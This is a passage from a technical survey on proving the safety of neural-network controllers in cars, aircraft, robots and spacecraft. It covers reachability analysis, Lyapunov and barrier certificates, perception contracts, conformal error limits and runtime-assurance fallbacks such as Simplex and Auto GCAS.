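*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies branch-and-bound, which has greatly improved the verification of single networks, to the closed loop. Its program, CLIPPER, links copies of the controller and the plant model, one pair for each time step, into a single formula for the entire run. It can then express limits on a late state in terms of the starting state, which preserves the relations that a step-by-step calculation loses. When the limits are too loose, CLIPPER can split a neuron's cases or the range of a state at any point in the run. In an ablation on two benchmarks, splitting both the starting set and intermediate states gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

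CLIPPER was tested on 12 problems from the 2025 competition. It proved six of the eight requirements that hold and computed the reachable sets for the four that do not. CORA handled eight of the 12 problems and immrax handled seven. CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds on cruise control, compared with 60 seconds for CORA, but it took 865 seconds on the harder navigation problem, compared with 265 seconds for CORA. CLIPPER represents reachable sets as upright boxes, which introduces wrapping error when a vehicle turns. No tool solved the quadrotor or docking problems.

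CORA did prove the quadrotor requirement in the competition itself, but the comparison used stepped versions of all the plants because CLIPPER needs time to advance in steps. These versions assume that speed stays constant within each step. For a car braking from 15 m/s at 6 m/s² in steps of 0.1 seconds, this gives a braking distance of 19.5 metres instead of 18.75. Overestimating the distance is safe here, but the same assumption would dangerously underestimate the distance covered by a car that speeds up. A stepped proof also checks the requirement only at the ends of steps, so it could miss a robot cutting the corner of an obstacle in between. To extend the proof to the real motion, engineers have to add limits on both errors.

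Engineers can also work backwards from the unsafe states. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute the set of states from which the controlled machine could reach an unsafe state within the time limit. If the set contains no starting state, the machine is safe for that time. The computed set may include extra states but must not miss any. To prove that the machine reaches its goal, they compute the states from which it is certain to do so under every disturbance. Here they can leave out some valid states, but every state they include must be valid. They combine the backward calculation with the usual forward one and report better results, although calculating backwards through a network is hard.

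### Proofs without a time limit

Reachability can also prove safety for unlimited time if the set of reachable states stops growing. The scooter starts within 1 degree of upright, and after one step it is within 0.6 degrees. Because this range lies inside the original one, the same reasoning applies to every later step, so calculating one step proves that the tilt never exceeds 1 degree.

A Lyapunov function, V, gives this kind of proof without computing a sequence of sets. It assigns each state a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the machine should settle at x = 0, the conditions are:

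V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(next x) < V(x) for every other x

For the scooter, an obvious choice is V(x) = |x|. Since |next x| is at most 0.5|x| + 0.1, V falls whenever the tilt is more than 0.2 degrees. At smaller tilts, the disturbance can increase V. So the proof shows that the scooter settles to within 0.2 degrees of upright, but not that it becomes still.

V can itself be a neural network. Li and colleagues' tutorial on α,β-CROWN explains how to check the third condition in that case. The verifier treats the plant, the controller and V as one formula and looks for limits on V(next x) − V(x) over a box of states, splitting the box where necessary. At x = 0 both values are zero, so V cannot fall there and the check has to allow a small tolerance. One of the tutorial's examples requires:

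V(next x) < 0.9 V(x) + 10⁻⁶

This proves only that V falls to about 10⁻⁶ / 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, which is close enough for most machines. The arithmetic is the same as that which gave 0.2 for the scooter.

The state can also leave the box even if V decreases everywhere inside it, and nobody has checked the condition outside. Engineers therefore look for the largest c for which all states with V(x) ≤ c lie inside the box, and check that one step from any of these states cannot leave the box. A trajectory that starts in this set can never leave it, because V would have to rise. This set is the certified region of attraction, which can be much smaller than the box.

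Many machines do not need to settle anywhere and only have to stay out of danger. For these, engineers can use a barrier function, h, which is non-negative only in safe states. If h is non-negative at the start and can never become negative, the machine stays safe. For the car, a suitable choice is the gap g minus the distance it needs to brake from speed v at 6 m/s²:

h = g − v²/12

While the car brakes with deceleration a, the gap shrinks at the rate v and the term v²/12 shrinks at the rate va/6. So h changes at the rate v(a/6 − 1), which is never negative as long as a is at least 6. Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian 25 metres ahead at the correct distance. The car covers up to 6 metres while it waits for the next update and for the brakes to take hold, which leaves a gap of at least 19 metres. At that point h is at least 19 − 18.75 = 0.25. The network's proven minimum of 6 m/s²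 keeps h from falling, provided that the road gives enough grip, so the car stops at least 25 centimetres short of the pedestrian. Engineers can also use a barrier function to correct commands while the machine is running.

### Training a controller with its certificate

Finding such a function by hand is practical for a car braking in a straight line but rarely for a drone. Researchers therefore train the function, which they call a certificate, together with the controller. They can choose a form that satisfies some conditions automatically. If φ is any neural network, for example, then

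V(x) = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + 0.01 |x|²

is zero at x = 0 and positive everywhere else, whatever the network's parameters. Only the decrease remains to be learned. The training program samples states, simulates one step from each and adds a penalty wherever V fails to fall by enough. It then adjusts the parameters of both networks to reduce the penalty.

A low penalty on sampled states proves nothing about the states between them, so a verifier searches the whole box. If it finds a state where the Lyapunov function V rises, the engineers add that state and others near it to the training data, train again and repeat the search. Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao used a loop of this kind in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). The loop ends with a proof if the verifier finds no more violations, but it may never end, because removing a violation in one place can create another elsewhere. Failure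 to find a proof does not show that the controller is unstable, since a different V might have worked.

Certified training uses the verifier's bounds to train the network. It penalises the highest value that V(next x) − V(x) could take anywhere in a small box, instead of its value at one point. The resulting networks are more likely to satisfy the condition and easier to verify. In the 2024 preprint *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound*, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues applied this method to a drone that moves in a vertical plane, a system with six state variables. They report that verification was more than five times as fast as for a controller trained with counterexamples, and that the certified region was 16 times as large. A full quadrotor has twelve state variables, and the number of boxes to check can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

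### Repairing a controller that fails

When a controller fails verification, retraining can change its behaviour everywhere, including where it was safe. ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, changes only the commands that cause the failure. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and give one fixed command in each. It runs a reachability analysis until a set of reachable states includes an unsafe one, then looks for another command that keeps the machine safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for commands that stay safe for one step longer. It records states from which it has shown that failure is unavoidable, to avoid searching from them again. Repairs for different failures may require different commands in the same cell, so ReachECO has to find a combination of commands that repairs all the failures.

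They tested this on a car following another that drives at constant speed. The two state variables were the gap and the relative speed. The starting states covered about 96 per cent of those from which the car could still avoid a crash, for gaps of up to 100 metres. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers they tried and proved them safe for unlimited time, taking 19 seconds on average. It changed about 13 per cent of the cells, mostly near the edge of the losing set. When they gave it the exact losing set in advance, it took 2 seconds and changed 8 per cent. A method that retrained the same kind of controller with the same information also reached a proof, but it took 25 seconds and changed 97 per cent.

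In a navigation task with four state variables, the original controller caused no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, yet the reachability analysis could not certify it. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated runs almost never entered some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether the repairs removed a rare danger that the simulations missed or changed harmless commands to compensate for an overly large enclosure. This hardly matters when the change is small, because the repaired controller has a proof either way.

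They also certified three controllers for spacecraft docking, a task that no tool in the competition solved. But they used their own controllers and could change them, whereas the competition requires a proof for one fixed network. Engineers who are still designing a machine can also change its controller.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in how long their guarantees last and what engineers have to provide:

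| Method | Time covered | State variables in the results above | What it needs besides a plant model with error limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | Usually 1 to 40 seconds; unlimited if the set stops growing | 2 to 12 | A set of starting states |
| Lyapunov or barrier function | Unlimited | 1 to 6 | A suitable function, found by hand or by training |
| Repair by reachability | A fixed number of steps, or unlimited | 2 to 4 | A controller with finitely many cells, which the engineers may change |

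Reachability analysis suits a manoeuvre that ends, such as an emergency stop, and an existing controller. A certificate is better suited to a pacemaker or a walking robot, whose operation has no set end point. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues observe that industry widely uses sampling because it scales well, although it cannot provide a formal guarantee. For a complicated machine, engineers may have to prove limits for a simplified part and test the rest by sampling.

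The results above, from the competition, CLIPPER and ReachECO, all come from mathematical models of the plant, most of them without any disturbance. An older study, *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller* (Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues, 2020), also tested its controllers on a real car. The team trained a dozen networks to steer a small car from laser distance measurements. Their verification tools could handle about 40 laser beams, far fewer than a scanner of this kind normally provides. In surroundings similar to the model, verified controllers were much more likely to drive the real car safely, but the real scanner also produced patterns of faulty readings that could mislead the network.

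## Guarantees when the machine sees through a learned model

The proof that the car stops in time holds if the pedestrian detector overestimates the distance by at most 5.2 metres, but nobody has yet shown that the detector stays within this limit. A verifier cannot check this as it did for the brake network, because no formula defines which images show a pedestrian.

### Dividing the work

Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, expect full formal verification of perception to remain difficult for the foreseeable future. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, instead prove that the machine stays safe as long as the perception error stays within a limit. They then use images with known true values to test whether the error stays within that limit.

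Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares this to driving with an imprecise speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 below the limit.

### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra and his colleagues at the University of Illinois call such a limit a perception contract. For each true state x, the contract M(x) is the set of estimates that the perception system may return. It must satisfy two conditions:

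Conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every state x in R and every environment e considered

Correctness: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R for every state x in R and every estimate y in M(x)

Here h is the perception system, e stands for environmental factors such as light and fog, g is the controller and f is the plant model. R is an invariant set inside the safe set. If both conditions hold, the machine never leaves R.

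The permitted error can vary with the state. A car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error than a car at the edge. Astorga and colleagues fitted contracts of this kind for a lane-following electric vehicle and a farm robot that drives between crop rows. A learning program proposes a formula that covers all the recorded pairs of true and estimated positions. A solver looks for a pair that satisfies the formula but would take the vehicle out of R, and the program revises the formula until the solver finds none. This proves that the contract is correct, but the evidence that the learned model conforms to it comes from tests. Astorga and colleagues report that the contracts also identified safe estimates with high precision on images from further runs.

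Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, applied the idea to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. It starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and must stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway. A neural network finds key points of the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position. The contract is a ball of permitted estimates around a centre, and both the centre and the radius depend on the true state. Li, Yang and colleagues wanted at least 90 per cent of estimates to fall inside it. A standard inequality gives the number of samples for estimating this share to within ε with confidence 1 − δ:

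n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, n is about 34,500, and they used 40,000. They then computed the reachable set under all the estimates the contract allows. Whenever the set left the corridor, their algorithm split the starting positions, removed some lighting conditions and refitted the contract.

After 12 rounds, the reachable set stayed inside the corridor, and 92.4 per cent of the sampled estimates satisfied the contract. The algorithm also mapped out an operating domain, which excluded some conditions with almost normal daylight because glare from a low sun hid the runway's key points. All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions stayed within the corridor, while eight of ten in the excluded conditions left it.

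However, the safety theorem requires every estimate to satisfy the contract. In the 30 safe landings, 98.6 per cent of about 30,000 estimates did, with an average of nearly 14 violations per landing. The aircraft evidently tolerates some larger errors, but the proof does not cover them. The sampling inequality also assumes the contract was fixed before the samples were drawn, but the algorithm fits the contract to those same samples, so the fresh simulations are better evidence.

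The paper's second study required a drone to fly through a series of gates. Li, Yang and colleagues settled for a conformance of only 70 per cent because the drone's vision was so sensitive to conditions. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe a later version of the method in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*. It uses a Lyapunov function to show that the aircraft settles to within 3.6 metres of its planned path. They found conditions in which this proof succeeds for rendered images and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports. According to Nautilus, in early 2024 the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the group's guarantees for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier.

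### Replacing the camera with a generator

Researchers have also tried to include the images in the proof. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues studied an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera on its wing. They trained a generator, a network that produces a plausible runway image for a given position and heading. Two more inputs account for other variation, such as whether a centreline dash is visible. They then fed the generator's output into the network that reads the images. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so a verifier can handle it.

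They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the range of steering commands in each. The aircraft provably stays on the runway from almost any position, as long as it is not pointing too far from the centreline. If it starts on the runway with a heading within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz, Corso and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. Rain, other times of day and a real camera are outside the proof. The researchers measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one, but a small distance does not guarantee the same steering command, and the measurement covers only training images. They also excluded extreme values of the two additional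 inputs because these often gave distorted images. A proof using a similar generator for the braking car would not cover how the detector responds to pedestrians unlike those in the generator's training images.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) makes the calculation tighter by analysing several time steps together, much as CLIPPER does, but it does not remove this gap. In one taxiing test with cells twice as wide and high, analysing two steps at once proved the aircraft safe at three seconds, which the older method and a one-step version could not do. The paper also verifies a braking system that uses generated images.

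### Treating perception errors as chance

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) statistically analyzes TaxiNet, a network that Boeing developed for an experimental taxiing system. It divides the aircraft's positions into a few classes and uses a table of how often TaxiNet mistakes one class for another. A Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one and on chance, then gives the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

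This calculation can be far too optimistic if errors persist. Suppose half of a car's approaches are in the dark, where the detector misses a pedestrian in half of the images, and that it misses none in daylight. Overall, it misses in one image out of four, so if misses were independent, ten in a row would occur about once in a million approaches. But darkness lasts for the whole approach, so the true rate is half of (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 2,000. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore builds separate models of TaxiNet's errors for bright and dark images. Errors may still persist within each group, for example when a shadow stays in view.

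### Assuming the worst error at every moment

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) give the controller the true state plus an error that may take the most harmful value within its limits at every moment, so they need no assumptions about how errors follow one another. Working backwards from failure, they compute, for each starting state, the smallest safety margin these errors could leave. If the margin is positive, the machine is safe from that state for the period covered.

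For an aircraft taxiing by camera, one analysis set the error limits to cover a chosen share of the errors in a test set. The controller was provably safe for 20 seconds with limits that covered up to 99.68 per cent of those errors. At 99.7 per cent it failed, but controllers with other steering gains remained safe, so the method can also help engineers choose a controller. These percentages apply to individual estimates from simulator images, not to whole journeys. An aircraft that makes 200 estimates in 20 seconds would exceed the 99.68 per cent limits about 0.6 times on average.

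Lin and colleagues also studied a rover whose position error grows by 10 centimetres a second in each direction while it drives in the dark. They calculated how long it can safely drive before switching on its headlights. Ten thousand random runs from each state missed many dangerous states that the worst-case calculation found, because random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way. The drawback of the worst-case calculation is its computing time. The taxiing problem needed a grid of about a million points for three state variables, and each further variable would multiply that number by about 100.

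### Conformal prediction

All these proofs need an error limit. Split conformal prediction, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, derives one from recorded errors without assuming anything about the network or the shape of the error distribution. The engineers train the detector on one set of data and keep a separate set for calibration.

Suppose they record 199 approaches to pedestrians and measure the true distance with a more accurate instrument. They take one error from each approach and sort the errors by size. If the next approach comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 possible places in the order. It therefore has a 190 in 200 chance, or 95 per cent, of being no larger than the 190th smallest recorded error. In general, for n errors and a permitted failure probability α, the limit is the kth smallest, where

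k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

A missed pedestrian counts as an infinite error. If the detector misses ten or more of the 199, the 190th smallest error is infinite and the method gives no useful limit.

The car needs a limit that holds throughout its stop, which may take five seconds, or 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. The engineers can divide the 5 per cent risk equally, giving each step a failure probability of 0.001. They then need at least 999 recorded runs, because with fewer, no recorded error is large enough to serve as the limit. Even with 999, the limit at each step is the largest error recorded there. Another method, which needs fewer runs, is to take only the largest error from each of 199 runs and apply the original calculation to those errors. The same limit then applies at every step, so large errors far from the pedestrian also raise the limit close by.

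Suppose this less demanding method gives an overestimate of at most 1.5 metres. The car needs 24.8 metres to stop, including the wait for the next command, so it needs a reported distance of at least 26.3 metres. If the detector first reports a pedestrian at 25 metres, the true distance may be only 23.5 metres, and the car could hit them at 3.9 m/s (14 km/h). For a pedestrian visible from further away, the network brakes fully once the reported distance falls to 30 metres. The true distance is then at least 28.5 metres, which leaves 3.7 metres to spare.

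The target is at most 10⁻⁷ failures per encounter, but the detector's error may exceed the 1.5-metre limit on one approach in 20. At that rate, the fleet's 10,000 daily encounters would produce about 500 such errors a day. Many would be harmless, but conformal prediction does not limit their size. Using conformal prediction to set a limit that fails with probability 10⁻⁷ would require at least 9,999,999 recorded approaches, or about 1,000 days of driving by the whole fleet with an unchanged detector. To keep the detector to its third of the allowed failure probability, the engineers would need about 30 million approaches.

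### What coverage does and does not promise

The 95 per cent is an average over the calibration sets the engineers might have collected and the approaches that might follow. With 199 recordings, about one calibration set in 20 gives a limit that covers less than 92.3 per cent of future approaches. If the engineers instead set the limit at the 195th smallest error, it covers at least 95 per cent of future approaches for about 97 in every 100 calibration sets.

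Neither version gives a guarantee for a particular pedestrian. Suppose 90 per cent of approaches are in daylight, where the limit holds 99 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent are at dusk, where it holds 59 per cent of the time. Average coverage is 95 per cent, but a person crossing at dusk has much less protection. As with dry and wet roads, the average also depends on how common each condition is. If half of the approaches in winter are at dusk, average coverage falls to 79 per cent.

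The car can also cause distribution shift. A new brake controller changes the positions from which the camera sees pedestrians, so errors recorded with the old controller may no longer be representative. *Perceive with Confidence* (Dixit et al., 2024) addresses this by calibrating a robot's perception over whole environments, so that the limit on perception error holds whichever path the robot takes through a new environment.

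### Repairs and their price

One remedy is to calibrate separately for daylight and dusk. This requires enough recordings of each condition, and the car has to recognise which condition it is in. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed another remedy, giving more weight to recorded errors from conditions that have become more common. This requires knowing how much more common they are, and it cannot help with conditions absent from the recordings.

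Liviu Aolaritei and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy–Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025), instead allow for a limited change of unknown kind, in which most errors grow by at most ε and a fraction ρ of cases may change arbitrarily. To keep 95 per cent coverage with ρ = 0.03, the engineers aim for 98 per cent on the old data. They take the 196th smallest of the 199 errors and add ε. If that error is 2.2 metres and ε is 0.3, the limit rises from 1.5 to 2.5 metres and the car needs a reported distance of 27.3 metres. The engineers also have to justify ε and ρ, and they cannot do so with calibration data from the old conditions. For a failure rate of 10⁻⁷, ρ would have to be smaller than 10⁻⁷, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that for a city street.

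The limit can also adapt while the car is in use. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed widening it after each failure and narrowing it slightly after each success. The long-run failure rate then approaches the chosen level even if conditions keep changing. But the method works only if the true distance is available afterwards, and the limit widens only after an error that may already have injured someone.

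In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) invert the perception contract. For a given estimate, they compute the set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. If the detector reports a pedestrian at 30 metres and may overestimate by up to 1.5 metres, the car acts as though the pedestrian were at 28.5. They tested this on simulated cruise control in various weather conditions, using 45 scenarios in which the original system had failed. The correction prevented 33 of the failures and increased the average completion time by only 2.8 per cent in the corrected scenarios. They suggest that the other 12 failed because the true state lay outside the computed set. Because they learned these sets from data, the correction can also fail in unfamiliar weather.

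Other sensors can reduce a system's dependence on its camera. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an emergency braking system that uses the median of three distance estimates, from a radar, a laser and a learned camera system. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does so if there is no rain or snow, but the camera system has no guarantee. When both conditions hold, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports, because two of the three estimates are within the error limit and the median cannot lie outside the range between them. Engineers can prove this case and use testing for the others. However, in the most important case, braking for a pedestrian, the car could still depend on its camera because the pedestrian may be too narrow for the radar's guarantee to apply.

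## Adding a monitor and a proven fallback

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a controller they cannot verify, provided they verify the parts that can overrule it. A monitor checks the machine's state while it operates, and a simpler controller takes over before an accident becomes unavoidable. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) aims to keep any unexpected behavior that remains in the learned component from affecting safety.

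### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the best-known design of this kind. It consists of an unproven high-performance controller, a fallback controller, a monitor and a switch. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them while the systems ran. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback does not have to do everything the learned controller does. A fallback that can only brake is enough for the car, even though it cannot park or overtake.

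The monitor must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the machine safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the machine within its limits from then on. Because the monitor checks only at intervals, it must switch slightly before the machine leaves the set of recoverable states. A common rule is to shrink this set by the furthest the state can move in one interval.

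For the braking car, the monitor receives a distance estimate every 0.1 seconds and switches to full braking when

reported distance ≤ stopping distance + perception margin + speed × 0.1 s

At 15 m/s on a dry road, the stopping distance is 23.3 metres, the detector may overestimate the distance by 1.5 metres, and the car travels another 1.5 metres before the next check. The monitor therefore switches to the fallback when the reported distance falls to 26.3 metres. If the reported distance is just above that, the true distance is more than 24.8 metres now and will be more than 23.3 metres at the next check, so the car can safely wait until then.

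| Speed | Fallback deceleration | Stopping distance | Switch at a reported distance of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 6 m/s² | 3.6 m | 5.6 m |
| 10 m/s | 6 m/s² | 11.3 m | 13.8 m |
| 15 m/s | 6 m/s² | 23.3 m | 26.3 m |
| 15 m/s | 4 m/s² | 32.6 m | 35.6 m |

A gentler fallback is more comfortable but has to take control 9 metres earlier. The table also assumes that the learned controller does not accelerate between checks. If it accelerates from 10 m/s at 3 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, the engineers have to add 0.6 metres to the stopping distance.

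The small brake network verified earlier already commands at least 6 m/s² at a reported distance of 30 metres, so switching at 26.3 metres would change little. The monitor becomes valuable when engineers replace that network with one that nobody can verify. In that case, the proof that the car stops no longer depends on the controller, but it still depends on the detector's error limit and the road's grip.

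For more complicated machines, engineers can compute the recoverable set in advance, for example with a Lyapunov function. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* instead computes reachable sets while the vehicle drives. If the vehicle's set overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's set, the fallback takes over.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows the switch back once the system is safe and stable again. If the monitor used the same threshold for both switches, the two controllers could alternate several times a second, so engineers usually require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it away.

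### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts the Simplex switch with filters that change commands gradually. A barrier-function filter looks for the safe command closest to the one that the learned controller gave:

choose u in U to minimise |u − u_L|², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −κ h(x)

Here x is the state, u_L is the learned controller's command, u is the command that the filter sends on, and U is the set of commands that the actuators can carry out. The barrier function h changes at the rate ḣ(x, u) under the command u. The positive constant κ determines how quickly the machine may approach a limit. Far from the limit, h is large and almost any command satisfies the condition. At h = 0, the condition requires that h not fall, so h can't become negative and the machine stays safe.

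For many machines, ḣ is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly enough to repeat at every control step.

For the car, u is the deceleration and h is the gap minus v²/12, as before. The condition then becomes:

u ≥ 6 (1 − κh/v)

At 15 m/s with κ = 1 per second, the filter requires no braking at a gap of 33.75 metres, at least 3 m/s² at 26.25 metres and at least 6 m/s² at 18.75 metres. If the learned controller commands 1 m/s² at 26.25 metres, the filter raises this to 3, but it leaves a command of 4 unchanged. With κ = 3, the filter first acts at 23.75 metres and the braking increases more sharply. A real filter would first subtract the perception margin and allowances for the brake delay and monitoring interval from the gap.

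Finding an h for which a suitable command always exists is difficult, especially for an aircraft with limits on how fast it can roll and climb.

### Always having a way out

Predictive filters avoid this difficulty by keeping a backup plan. At each step, the filter simulates the learned controller's command followed by a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill. If the simulated machine stays within its limits and ends in a state where it can remain safe, the filter allows the command and stores the manoeuvre as the new plan. Otherwise, it carries out the plan it stored at the previous step. The machine therefore always has a safe plan, provided it starts with one and the simulation allows for every error in the model.

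*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that such checks can also remove the need to prove the fallback safe in advance. Even the fallback can then be a neural network, because the monitor checks each plan before relying on it. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

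The backup manoeuvre can also supply the missing barrier function. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, define it as the smallest safety margin along the manoeuvre:

h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ(T, x)), min_{0≤t≤T} h(φ(t, x)) }

φ(t, x) is the state that the machine reaches t seconds after starting the manoeuvre from x, and T is how far ahead the filter looks. The function h is the margin to the stated limits, such as a minimum altitude. The function h_b is non-negative in states from which the backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. As long as h_I is non-negative, the machine still has a way out. Their filter then mixes the two commands:

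u = (1 − λ) u_d + λ u_b, with λ = exp(−β h_I)

u_d is the command from the pilot or learned controller, u_b is the backup command, and β is a constant that determines how early the backup takes effect. The backup contributes about 5 per cent of the command when βh_I is 3, and all of it when h_I reaches zero. This method requires no optimisation and works for machines with many state variables. But the margin depends on the chosen manoeuvre, so a poor manoeuvre makes the filter intervene earlier than necessary.

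A shield instead checks commands against a table, a method that Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Engineers divide the states into a finite number of cells and list the cells that each command could lead to. They mark the unsafe cells, then keep marking any cell where every command could lead to a marked cell, until there are no more to mark. In each remaining cell, the shield allows only commands that cannot lead to a marked cell.

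If the engineers divide the car's gap into 60 steps and its speed into 15, they get 900 cells, and checking a command takes one look-up. Shields also suit rules about sequences of events, such as giving way before entering a junction. But a drone with 12 state variables and ten steps for each would need a trillion cells. Coarser cells save memory, but the shield must then treat every state in a cell as the worst one, so it blocks more harmless commands.

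### Experience in aircraft

The most successful example protects against human error rather than neural network error. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents fighter pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, for example after losing consciousness in a tight turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The system predicts collisions from navigation data, a terrain map and a model of the aircraft's performance. At the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

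More than 600 US Air Force F-16s carry the system, and Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says it can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, the US Navy will also install it on two types of aircraft.

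Counting a save means judging what would have happened otherwise, and experts can disagree. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes three incidents involving a different version of the system on the F-22. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one as definite. Even so, Auto GCAS is strong evidence that a simple fallback can work in service. But its task is easier than the car's, because the ground doesn't move and the system has a map of it.

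Singletary and colleagues tested their filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research on autonomous flight. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. In five flights in September 2024, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. In one test, the pilot tried to fly below a floor of 18,700 feet and above a ceiling of 22,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them.

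The team counts all 14 test points as successes, although the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. This happened because the filter limited only the commanded force, and the real actuators overshot the command. The underlying model also treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind. The flights support the filter's practical value, but they also show that a proven limit did not hold exactly on the real aircraft. The filter should work the same way with a learned controller, but the flights did not test this.

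Learned controllers have flown too, though not always with an automatic fallback. In 2022 Darren Cofer and colleagues reported a flight test of a collision-avoidance neural network under runtime assurance. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* describes AI agents flying the X-62 through missile-evasion manoeuvres while human pilots stood by to take over. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the same aircraft made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed jet in eight flights in 2026, and mentions no automatic fallback. The X-62 flights show that AI can fly a fighter but provide little evidence about automatic safety filters.

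Spacecraft engineers are combining both kinds of protection. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trust gap" in which engineers don't trust AI controllers enough to test them widely, but need more testing to trust them. The framework includes a watchdog, which monitors the neural network's internals for signs that performance is about to fall, and guardrails, which enforce hard limits on what the spacecraft does. Hobbs and colleagues used it to take a learned attitude controller from simulation to a test in orbit. A fallback can help close the trust gap by limiting the damage an unproven controller can do during a test.

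ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at the design stage. An input manager supplies data to a safety monitor, which can trigger a switch from the complex function to a recovery function. The complex function can be a learned autopilot or a commercial product whose source code is unavailable, and a human can act as the recovery function. One aim is to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, which makes the practice attractive for learned components. The safety-related parts must still meet the assurance level set by a safety assessment.

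Engineers also have to decide which limits the monitor should enforce. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) uses a hazard analysis to derive these limits for learned autopilots that fly in formation. If the analysis overlooks a hazard, even a monitor that works well will not protect against it.

### Filters for large robot policies

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and outputs movements for a robot. These models are too large to verify, so researchers have started to filter their commands instead.

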